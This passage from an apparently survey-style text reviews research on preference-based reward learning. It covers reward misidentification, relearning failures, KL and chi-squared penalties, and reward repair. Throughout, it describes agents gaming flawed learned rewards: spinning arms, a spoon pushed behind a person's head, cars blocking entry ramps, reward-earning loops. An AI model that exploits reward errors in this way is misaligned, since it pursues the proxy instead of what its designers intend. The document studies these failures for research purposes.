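In the earlier experiments, gaps in the training data could usually explain why a frozen reward model failed. Christiano and colleagues' early labels covered only unskilled behaviour, and Xu and Denil's included no scenes with the cubes out of sight. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tried to rule out such gaps. They gave their reward models tens of thousands of correct labels on behaviour ranging from expert to random, and every input needed to compute the true reward. The models predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly, but the agents trained on them learned bad policies. Tien and colleagues call this combination reward misidentification.

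### 52,326 comparisons and three failures

The main experiment used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, which Christiano and colleagues also used in their tests, an arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot arm must carry food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on the person's arm.

Tien and colleagues trained an expert on each task's true reward, then replaced a fraction of its actions with random ones, using six fractions from 0 to 1. They labelled every pair among 324 of the resulting trajectories by true return, which gave 52,326 synthetic labels. After fitting a reward model to these labels, they froze it and trained a new agent on it for a million steps. They averaged the results over three random seeds and compared them with those of an agent trained on the true reward.

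The table gives the learned model's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between 60 unseen trajectories, then the two agents' success rates. The last two columns give the total reward the model assigned to each agent's behaviour.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of first agent | Learned reward of second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
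| Reacher | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Bad policies can also come from a learning algorithm that fails to optimise a good reward. In that case the reward model would score the good agent above the bad one, and more training might close the gap. Here the model gave the bad agent trained on it a higher score on all three tasks, so optimising that reward more effectively would not have favoured the good behaviour.

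The same check had the opposite result on HalfCheetah. With 52,326 labels, the learned reward was 816 for the agent trained on the true reward and 191 for the agent trained on the learned reward, so Tien and colleagues attribute the second agent's poor running to the optimiser. They say the reward model was sound because HalfCheetah's true reward is simple. With only 780 labels, the learned reward was higher for the bad agent trained on it than for the agent trained on the true reward.

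More labels raised success on Feeding from 0.06 with 780 labels to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with 52,326. Success on Reacher rose only from 0.04 to 0.10, and on Itch Scratching it never exceeded 0.01. The gains may have been limited partly because even the largest set compares only 324 trajectories. If each of the six noise levels supplied 54 of them, about 84% of the pairs compare different levels. Any feature that changes steadily as behaviour gets more random will predict most of those labels, whether or not it matters for the task.

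### A spoon behind the head

The error in Feeding has the same form as the one in the track example, where the model learned "reward = x". Let d be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth along a line through the face, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, −|d|. The model learned d instead, which equals −|d| in front of the mouth, and almost every trajectory approaches from there. With the spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, both terms are −20, but 15 centimetres behind it, the true term is −15 and the learned term is +15.

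The model had learned something close to d. Tien and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which Michaud and colleagues had used on learned rewards two years earlier. The map showed an almost constant positive slope for this input, whereas a correct model's slope would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth. The model correctly ranked feeding above spilling, but it ranked pushing the spoon into and past the head above both.

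In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the model's output rose slightly with the speed of each joint. This effect was small at the speeds in the training data, but for a spinning arm it exceeded the reward for reaching the target. The Itch Scratching agent twirled the last section of its arm near the itch because the model overvalued the commands to two of the joints.

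### Distractors, capacity, label noise and hidden state

Tien and colleagues then tested what made misidentification worse. They first removed distractor features, which are inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as Reacher's joint speeds. Removing all of them improved the Reacher policy drastically, and each distractor left in lowered its performance by roughly the same amount. Removing distractors did not improve the Feeding policy, because the reward model had learned the wrong function of the spoon's relative position, which does belong in the true reward. No selection of inputs would fix that error.

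Larger reward networks helped consistently only in Feeding with the largest set of labels. In Reacher, increasing the network's size helped at first, but the largest network did worse than the smallest. Tien and colleagues compared two reward models using EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. The larger model was closer to the true reward on the labelled behaviour (0.210 compared with 0.233) but further from it on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 compared with 0.598).

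Label noise had a similar effect. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect rater: one that chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one that gives less weight to the early part of a clip, one that skips pairs of poor clips, and one that picks the wrong clip 10% of the time. Policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 gave worse policies than models with 0.985. The first rater matches the assumption behind the fitting procedure exactly and mislabelled only about 3% of pairs, yet policies trained with its labels were worse than those trained with perfectly consistent labels. Adding more of these noisy labels seemed to make the policies worse.

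To test the effect of hidden state, Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that record where the food is. The agent trained on this reward model brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent that also lacked these inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. A policy can learn to keep the spoon level without the food inputs if the reward drops when food falls, but a reward model without them can't lower the reward when that happens. When the reward model had the food inputs, its agent succeeded 97% of the time. This is far above the 60% in the main experiment, so either the settings differed or the results vary a lot between runs.

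In Itch Scratching, the true reward requires the tool to touch the target, move a minimum distance from the last point of contact and press with limited force. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the quantities needed to compute this, along with clean labels, more data and a larger network, and removed distractors, but the agent still failed. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. They suspect that networks tend to learn simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory rather than a rule that combines many variables, each relevant only in a particular situation.

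### Two remedies that failed

Optimising a misidentified reward pushes the agent away from the labelled behaviour, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising that departure. They trained a classifier to distinguish the labelled states and actions from those that agents reached, used its output to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four multiples they tried, between 0.01 and 10, helped. They had fixed the classifier before they trained the agent, so it was a second frozen network that the agent could exploit.

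Tien and colleagues also tried continued labelling. After each round of training, a program compared ten new trajectories from the latest policy with each other and with the old ones, and the reward model and policy trained further. After 50 rounds, the model still predicted preferences almost perfectly and the policy was still poor. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had concluded that ongoing feedback prevents this. The new result doesn't overturn that conclusion, because Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary and Ibarz and colleagues ran 500 rounds, but continued labelling was not enough here even with perfect labels.

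### Ripples, colours and better held-out tests

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds where they controlled the misleading feature. "Offline" means that all the labelled behaviour comes from a fixed set of recordings. In one group of tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, so a reward model can learn to reward standing still anywhere. In other tasks, the goal is nearly always in the same place, or the key that the agent must fetch is nearly always yellow, and the test removes this regularity.

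Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, chooses the recordings that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward and sorts them into a single list from best to worst. Six comparisons are enough to place a new recording in a list of 63, and its position then implies a label against each of those 63. A wrong answer early in the search affects many labels, and Chen and colleagues name sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

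Chen and colleagues trained a new agent on each finished reward model, with five seeds per method. In a task that required crossing a strip of lava, standard preference learning gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, and IMPEC gave 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. With the same method and task, some seeds produced a model that rewarded reaching the goal, and others produced one that rewarded the misleading feature. They found that the number of failed seeds determined the averages. IMPEC had the higher mean on most tasks, but they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. All the methods did badly when the agent had to go to a particular door.

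Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, looked for a test that would reveal the fault before any agent was trained. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. The standard reward model was right on 98% of new comparisons when the larger cube was red, but on 54% when the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, far below chance, because the model had learned to prefer the red cube. Their training method uses labels that come with a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", and makes the model base each preference on the part of its representation that matches the reason. With numerical inputs, this method reached 82% accuracy on swapped colours.

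In a separate set of tasks, reward model accuracy under changed conditions had a correlation of 0.92 with the success of the resulting policy. So held-out accuracy can predict policy success well if the held-out data break the misleading pattern. Building such a dataset requires knowing the pattern, and in Feeding nobody would have thought to collect comparisons with the spoon behind the head.

### What a small error guarantees

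Judging a learned reward by its closeness to the true one, rather than by its accuracy on preferences, may still not show how well a robot will perform. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) tested this for robot planners whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Across random users in three planning problems, the correlation between the accuracy of the weights and the reward collected averaged between 0.41 and 0.45. In one example, a user gives the length and jerkiness of a vehicle's path a weight of 0.5 each. An estimate of 0.4 and 0.6 is as far from the truth as one of 0.6 and 0.4, but on one route the first estimate lost 0.08 of reward compared with the best path and the second lost 0.52. On another route, the first lost 0.17 and the second lost nothing.

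They also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large, however close the weights are in direction. The result depends on paths with enormously different features. If the weights are off by a vector Δw, and the features of the chosen and best paths differ by Δφ, the loss is at most the length of Δw times the length of Δφ, so bounded features guarantee a bounded loss.

That argument needs the error to be small in every state. Training on data makes the average error small, and states that the data rarely contain count for little in an average. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), summarising a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, worked out what a small average error does guarantee. Let D be the distribution of states and actions in the reward model's training data. They call D safe, for an error level ε and a regret level L, if the following holds for every possible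 reward model $\hat R$ and every policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range}\,R}\right]\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{Reg}_R(\hat\pi)<L$$

The range of R is its highest value minus its lowest. Regret is also scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1.

If the data give some probability to every action in every state, then for any L there is an ε small enough to make D safe. As ε shrinks, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, until both have the same best policies. Fluri and colleagues calculate how small is small enough:

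$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J_R}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

$J_R$ is the expected return. Returns can't vary by more than the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so the first two factors together are at most 0.71. The third is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. With only ten settings for each of HalfCheetah's six torques, every state has a million possible actions, so the rarest pair has a probability of at most one in a million. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00000007. A better proof could loosen the bound by at most a factor of √2.

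Designers normally fix an error level and stop training when they reach it. For any fixed ε, many realistic data distributions are unsafe, meaning that a reward model can reach that error and still produce a policy with high regret. In a made-up example, an agent makes one choice, which is where to spend the episode. The true reward is 1 everywhere except in one corner, where it is 0, and the corner makes up 0.1% of the data. The reward model is right everywhere else but gives the corner 1, so its average error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Under this model, a policy that always stays in the corner is as good as any other, but its regret is 1, the maximum. If the model gave the corner 1.01, the corner would be the single best choice, and the average error would be 0.00101.

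The general proof uses the same method. For any bad policy whose states and actions have a total probability below ε in the data, one can build a reward model that gives the maximum reward for those states and actions and equals the true reward everywhere else. The model's average error is below ε, and the bad policy is optimal under it.

Collecting different data doesn't always help. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two visit the same state-action pair. The pairs they visit have a total probability of at most 1 in the data, so the pairs visited by at least one policy have a probability of at most ε. With ε = 0.001, a thousand such policies make every possible data distribution unsafe. Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test for safety, a set of linear inequalities on the data distribution D, but computing them requires the true reward.

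### What a KL penalty changes

Many methods that fine-tune an existing policy add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the starting policy produces outcome i, $p_i$ the probability under the trained policy, and $r_i$ the learned reward. Training maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Define

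$$p^*_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j q_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

The definition implies that $r_i = \beta\log p^*_i + \beta\log Z - \beta\log q_i$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the $q_i$ and leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p^*_i}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore p\*, in which each outcome's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the Bayesian reading, the starting policy is a prior belief and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

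Now apply this to the corner, with a starting policy that goes there 0.1% of the time, as in the data. If the model gives the corner 1, like everywhere else, nothing changes, and the penalised policy still goes there 0.1% of the time. The penalty has removed the danger in this case. To attract the policy, the model has to overrate the corner further. Suppose it gives the corner 2, which raises the average error to 0.002. At β = 1, the corner's share becomes

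$$\frac{0.001\times e^{2}}{0.001\times e^{2}+0.999\times e^{1}}=0.0027$$

or about 0.3%. Weaker penalties give a very different result:

| β | Share of episodes in the corner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.145 | 50% |
| 0.11 | 90% |

The regret equals the share of episodes that go to the corner, so reducing β from 1 to 0.11 makes a harmless error ruinous. More than half the episodes go to the corner once its predicted advantage exceeds β log(0.999/0.001), or 6.9β.

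This threshold rises slowly as places get rarer. A corner with a starting probability of one in a million needs an advantage of 13.8β, only twice the 6.9β needed at one in a thousand. But an average error of 0.002 allows the model to overrate that corner by as much as 2,000. Even at β = 1, a policy trained on such a model would go there almost every time. A penalty that works against moderate errors in uncommon states can therefore fail against huge errors in extremely rare ones.

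Fluri and colleagues prove that if the reward model's error is small enough, a policy trained with such a penalty will have lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best available once the penalty is counted. They also prove that, for a fixed error level and penalty, a data distribution is unsafe if it makes the worst policy's behaviour rare enough. A similar result covers the standard way of training language models, which uses labels on the starting model's own replies and a KL penalty. In that setting, regret can be high if every prompt has some bad reply that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

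Whether huge errors exist depends on the reward model. Limiting its output, as Ni and colleagues did, rules out errors of 2,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how often the starting policy's behaviour gets extreme errors. If these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with a KL divergence close to zero but are no better than the starting policy. For example, if an outcome has a learned reward of 1,000 and a starting probability of one in a million, choosing it 1% of the time adds 10 to the average learned reward for a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty improves the true result without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from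 two language reward models were consistent with light tails, but they think the errors are probably not independent of true quality.

In control tasks, designers usually penalize an agent at each step for choosing actions that differ from those of a starting policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that small changes in the actions can still lead to very different states, because they add up over many decisions. In a simulated diabetes task, the reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

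Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the policy visits each state and action, measured by the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_i p_i^2/q_i - 1$. This grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy concentrates on rare states. For the policy that spends 90% of its episodes in the 0.1% corner, the KL divergence is about 6 and the chi-squared divergence is about 800. The table gives the median true return over five seeds, in thousands, using the best strength for each penalty. In the traffic task, a few automated cars had to keep traffic moving and were rewarded for average speed.

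| Training | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Flawed reward, chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, which kept the average speed high. The penalty on actions fixed this, but in the glucose task it didn't improve on the starting policy. The penalty on states improved on the starting policy in both tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a classifier, as Tien and colleagues had, but kept retraining it on the policy's latest behaviour so that the agent couldn't exploit a fixed classifier. This may explain why they succeeded where Tien and colleagues failed, although the flawed rewards in these two tasks were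 hand-written formulas, not reward models.

They also proved a lower bound on the true improvement. Let r be the correlation between the flawed and the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward over that behaviour:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain on the flawed reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If r = 0.9, the gain on the flawed reward is 1, and the chi-squared divergence is 1, then the true gain is at least (1 − 0.44)/0.9 = 0.63. If the divergence is 10, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. Using the bound with a learned reward requires estimating r, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

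### From the worst case to the typical case

Under Fluri and colleagues' theorems, a data distribution is unsafe if even one reward model with low average error leads to a bad policy, however unlikely a real training run is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues treat the learning procedure as a black box, and they say that deep learning usually does better than its worst case. Gradient descent is not designed to place a network's errors where they would favour a terrible policy. In the corner example, an ordinary network would probably give the corner roughly the reward of its neighbours, and whether that is harmful depends on what surrounds it.

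Smoothness can also cause the error, as it did behind the head in Feeding. The optimiser acts like an adversary because it searches for errors, although it can't choose where they occur.

Some reward errors are harmless because they don't change which behaviour comes out best. For independent decisions, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates regret to the gap in reward between the best action and the next best. If the best action's true reward is 0.5 higher than the next best, and the model is wrong by less than 0.25 on each action, the choice stays the same. Tasks where one action is clearly best at each decision can therefore tolerate fairly large errors. When the top actions are nearly tied, small errors can change the choice, but each wrong choice loses little reward. A large error on an isolated action can still cause a large loss, and the worst-case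 proofs rely on errors of this kind.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a survey. The researchers generated thousands of small environments, including grids and random networks of up to 512 states. For each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and blended the two in different proportions to make flawed rewards of varying quality. They then optimised each flawed reward with gradually increasing strength. In 19.3% of their 30,400 cases, the true return fell after some point. This percentage counts any fall, however small, and depends on the environments and blends they chose. It doesn't estimate how often a reward model like those of Tien and colleagues will fail, because the flawed rewards were random mixtures, not networks fitted to labels.

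Tien and colleagues can't provide that estimate either, because they chose tasks that showed the problem. Their main results also come from reward models fitted to recorded behaviour before any agent had trained on them. Training one good agent is a harder test of a reward model than held-out accuracy, and researchers checked separately whether a second agent could learn from a model that had already done so.

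## 2022 to 2026: New agents trained on rewards that had worked before

McKinney and colleagues tested reward models that had already trained one good agent. They froze each model and used it to train a new agent, as Ibarz and colleagues had done in Atari games. The Atari test was brief and left open what makes the new agents' failures more or less severe, which McKinney and colleagues tried to find out in simulated control.

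### HalfCheetah with larger sampler budgets

Their system repeats Christiano and colleagues' loop for 50 rounds, with 2,000 comparisons in total. In each round, the sampler acts, a program compares 40 randomly chosen pairs of 50-step clips, the reward model is refit, and the sampler trains on the new reward. The reward model is a single network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The sampler learns with SAC, and the program recomputes the rewards in the sampler's stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

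McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's budget, the total number of steps it trains for during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million while keeping the number of labels fixed. If the steps are spread evenly, the sampler gets 20,000 between rounds at the smallest budget and 160,000 at the largest. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each frozen reward model, using the same algorithm and settings as the sampler.

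Samplers given more steps earned more ground-truth reward, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models (relearners) earned less. Judging the reward models by their samplers would have favored the 8-million-step setting, which produced the worst rewards for training new agents.

The proposed explanation is that the labels from longer runs cover a narrower range of behaviour. In an example run of 1 million steps, the labelled clips were spread over the whole range of true reward, while in one of 8 million steps they were bunched at the high end. The constant labelling rate makes such bunching likely, because the first million steps of an 8-million-step run include only about six of the 50 labelling rounds, or about 250 of the 2,000 labels. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model then overfits to fast running and gives poor supervision to an agent that can't run yet.

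Two invented reward models show how this could happen. Suppose the true reward is the cheetah's speed, the sampler ends up running at 8 metres per second, and nearly all labelled clips show speeds between 6 and 8.

| Speed (m/s) | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Both models are perfect on the labelled speeds, and the sampler works well with either because it already runs fast. A relearner starts at a speed near 0. Under model A it gets a reward of 6 per step whether it lies still or shuffles forward, so it has no incentive to speed up. Under model B it gets the most reward by lying still forever.

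A few comparisons between a slow clip and a fast one would rule out model B, which ranks them in the wrong order, but not model A, which correctly puts 6 below 8. Only comparisons between two slow clips can rule out model A, and these quickly become rare as the share of slow clips falls. If half of all clips are slow and pairs are drawn at random, 500 of the 2,000 comparisons are between two slow clips. If a tenth are slow, only 20 are.

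The HalfCheetah result fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate it, because a larger budget changes the spread of the labels and also gives the sampler more time to exploit errors in each intermediate reward model. A direct test would keep the 8-million-step sampler but choose its 2,000 comparisons evenly across levels of true reward. If the relearners recovered, the spread of the labels would be the cause. The reverse test would remove most of the slow clips from a 1-million-step run, which should make its relearners fail. A third test would start the relearner from a half-trained policy. If the reward model fails only for untrained agents, an agent that can already run should do well on it.

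There is also some evidence for the opposite case. In an appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (2023), a reward model trained on random behaviour was accurate on that behaviour but lost accuracy sharply when a trained policy took over from the random one. Both results are what one would expect if a reward model is reliable only near the behaviour it was trained on.

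### Two rooms and five networks

McKinney and colleagues also ran tests in small grid worlds, where a computer can work out the best policy for a learned reward directly. Relearners there optimise their reward almost perfectly, so a bad result is unlikely to come from failing to optimise a good reward, as it could in HalfCheetah.

In one task, a wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The true reward ranges from −1 to +10. The reward model takes only the agent's cell as input. Samplers soon settle in the inside room, so the labels provide little information about the outside one.

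Over 20 seeds with a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues instead averaged the outputs of five networks, each trained on its own resample of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves scored about the same with one network as with five, so the benefit was visible only in the relearners.

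The cause was reward delusions in the outside room. Averaging helps because the networks' errors in uncovered cells partly cancel. Suppose the outside room has 200 unlabelled cells, and each network gives each of them a random value with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the best inside cells score 2.7 above the average outside cell. The chance that at least one outside cell beats them is

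$$1-\left(1-0.0035\right)^{200}\approx 0.5$$

where 0.0035 is the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by 2.7 standard deviations. If five networks make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is 1/√5 = 0.45. An outside cell would now have to be 6 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that any of the 200 manages it is below one in a million.

The case for ensembles depends mostly on the networks making independent errors, which is more likely in the grid world. Each cell there has its own input to the network, so an unlabelled cell's predicted reward depends largely on the network's random starting weights, which differ between networks. In HalfCheetah every prediction uses the same few measurements, and networks trained on the same clips may well extrapolate in the same direction. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, five networks could all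 have learned to reward moving the spoon past the mouth, and averaging them would not have corrected the error. Xu and Denil had already found that taking the lowest of several predictions helped a simulated walker only for a while. McKinney and colleagues used a single network in HalfCheetah, so their evidence for ensembles comes from the grid world.

The budget effect appeared only in HalfCheetah. McKinney and colleagues also looked for it in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent starts in one corner and earns 10 for reaching the next corner. With more training, samplers and relearners both improved and then levelled off, and the relearners did slightly better than their samplers. They suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores too little and fails completely, so there is no gradual decline.

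The reward models in this grid did get worse by the measure Tien and colleagues used. Their EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after about 400,000 steps, but the relearners were unaffected. A distance between rewards therefore can't replace the retraining test.

McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple. They also warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training, which helped at a small scale, may not help at a large one.

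### What counts as learning a reward

McKinney and colleagues conclude from these failures that such a method learns a policy rather than a reward, and that the reward function is a training aid. But the policy may be all anyone wanted. Someone who needs a robot to fold towels can test how well the sampler folds them, keep its policy and delete the reward model. McKinney and colleagues grant this for a policy that only has to work passably in its exact training environment.

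Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, raise a different doubt about what the fitted function is. They think people compare clips by the quality of the decisions, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit assumes people compare them by the reward collected inside them. In their example, every step gives a reward of −1, so two two-step clips each total −2. One clip follows the best route, while the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than the best route would have. The usual model treats the clips as equally good, but most people would pick the one on the best route.

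A rater who judges this way is responding to the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where V\* is the best return available from state s, and Q\* is the return from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. Fitting the usual model to such a rater's answers yields an estimate of A\*, which the designer then uses as a reward.

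This mistake does little damage in the environment where the labels were collected. If the best action in every state scores exactly 0, no policy can total more than 0, and an agent can reach 0 without planning ahead by taking the top-scoring action each time. But errors in the estimated scores can make the wrong behavior score higher. If the scores around a four-step loop add up to +0.2 instead of 0 or less, an agent that repeats the loop for 1,000 steps earns 50, while one that finishes the task earns about 0.

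A new body is another matter. When transitions are deterministic, the advantage can be written as

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which is the true reward plus the potential term from Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, with V\* as the potential. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to strip out terms like this, because V\* depends on what the body can do. An estimate of A\* could pass McKinney and colleagues' test, where the relearner has the same body and the same physics as the sampler, and still give bad advice to a robot with a broken leg. Their test is therefore easier than some of the uses they have in mind for a reward. Knox and colleagues' account can't explain the HalfCheetah failures, because the labels there came from summed reward.

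Who is right depends on what happens after reward learning ends. If the robot, the task and the surroundings stay the same, the sampler's policy is enough, and a relearning failure doesn't matter. If the robot's body changes, the old policy may be useless. On Fu and colleagues' ant with disabled legs, a policy copied from the healthy ant did far worse than a new agent trained on the learned reward. The designer then needs a reward that works for other agents and doesn't encode the old body. The designer also needs a reusable reward when switching to a stronger optimiser, which will reach states that the sampler never visited and nobody labelled.

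The reply that "the policy is all we need" is sound only if the designer stops training the policy when the labels stop. A sampler that trains past the last label is learning from a frozen reward model, as a relearner does. The only difference is that the sampler starts from a good policy.

### Labels close to the policy or labels everywhere

If McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis is right, a designer should spread labels widely. Yet much of the work on reducing human labelling has found that concentrating labels helps. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) observed that elaborate schemes for choosing informative comparisons often do barely better than choosing at random. They argue that this happens because the chosen clips usually show behaviour the current policy no longer produces, so the answers don't help it. Their method,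 QPA, draws comparisons only from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten.

The table gives average final returns over five runs. PEBBLE, a widely used successor to Christiano and colleagues' system, picks the comparisons on which its reward networks disagree most.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
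| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |

The standard deviations for both methods are above 100 points on all three tasks, so the quadruped result is weak evidence and the walker result much stronger. QPA also reuses each label on many shorter clips and trains more often on recent experience, but Hu and colleagues found that changing only the choice of comparisons considerably improved performance on walking and running tasks. When they took 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole history instead, performance fell.

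They support the idea with a bound. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on average over the states and actions the current policy visits, and that this mix of states is steady over time. The errors at successive steps then add up, with discounting, to

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

So the policy's value under the learned reward is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. Hu and colleagues add α, the error of the network that estimates values. The bound does not limit the learned reward's error on states and actions the policy never visits.

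That freedom hurts a new agent trained on the learned reward, because the average is over one policy's states and the new agent starts in others, where ε could be enormous. The bound justifies local accuracy only for the policy that sampled the states. All of Hu and colleagues' scores also come from agents trained alongside their reward models.

The two findings may conflict less in practice than they seem to. QPA collects labels only on recent behaviour but keeps the old ones, so frequent rounds of labelling leave it with labels at every level of skill. On the walking and running tasks with 100 labels, it collected ten every 20,000 steps, about the same spacing as in McKinney and colleagues' smallest budget, where relearners did best. Problems would arise if the policy improved a great deal between rounds, as it probably does when they are 160,000 steps apart.

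Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) widened coverage another way, without extra labels, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. They also trained the first layers of the reward model to predict the state that follows each action, using every step the policy had ever taken. A final layer then learned the preferences. With 50 labels on the walking task, the sampler's return, averaged over training, rose from 21% to 66% of that of an agent with the true reward. On two manipulation tasks, one version of the method collapsed. The method may make the reward model harder to reuse on another body, because its representation of each action includes the action's effect on the original robot.

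### Repaired rewards and longer training

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill ran the retraining test on a different kind of learned reward, a flawed hand-written reward plus a learned correction. In each round, their method, PBRR, trains a policy on the current reward, then collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few human demonstrations.

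When the hand-written reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, a learned correction g can fix the ranking in two ways. Suppose the reward gives an exploitative trajectory 10 and the better reference trajectory 6. The correction can add 5 to the reference trajectory or subtract 5 from the exploitative one, and an ordinary preference loss is the same either way. But adding to the reference trajectory also raises the reward for every mediocre action in it. PBRR adds a penalty proportional to g² on the preferred trajectory, which is 25 times the penalty's weight for the first fix and zero for the second. Another penalty discourages changes to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. Both penalties shrink over the rounds in case the original reward is wrong in other ways.

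PBRR's comparisons are relevant to the argument about coverage because each one pairs a trajectory of the current policy with one from a quite different reference policy. Replacing half of them with comparisons between two trajectories of the current policy generally made learning less efficient and less stable, although this variant eventually did better in a pandemic-control task. A reference policy with random weights worked nearly as well as the default one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy's skill matters less than how much of the state space it covers that the trained policy doesn't.

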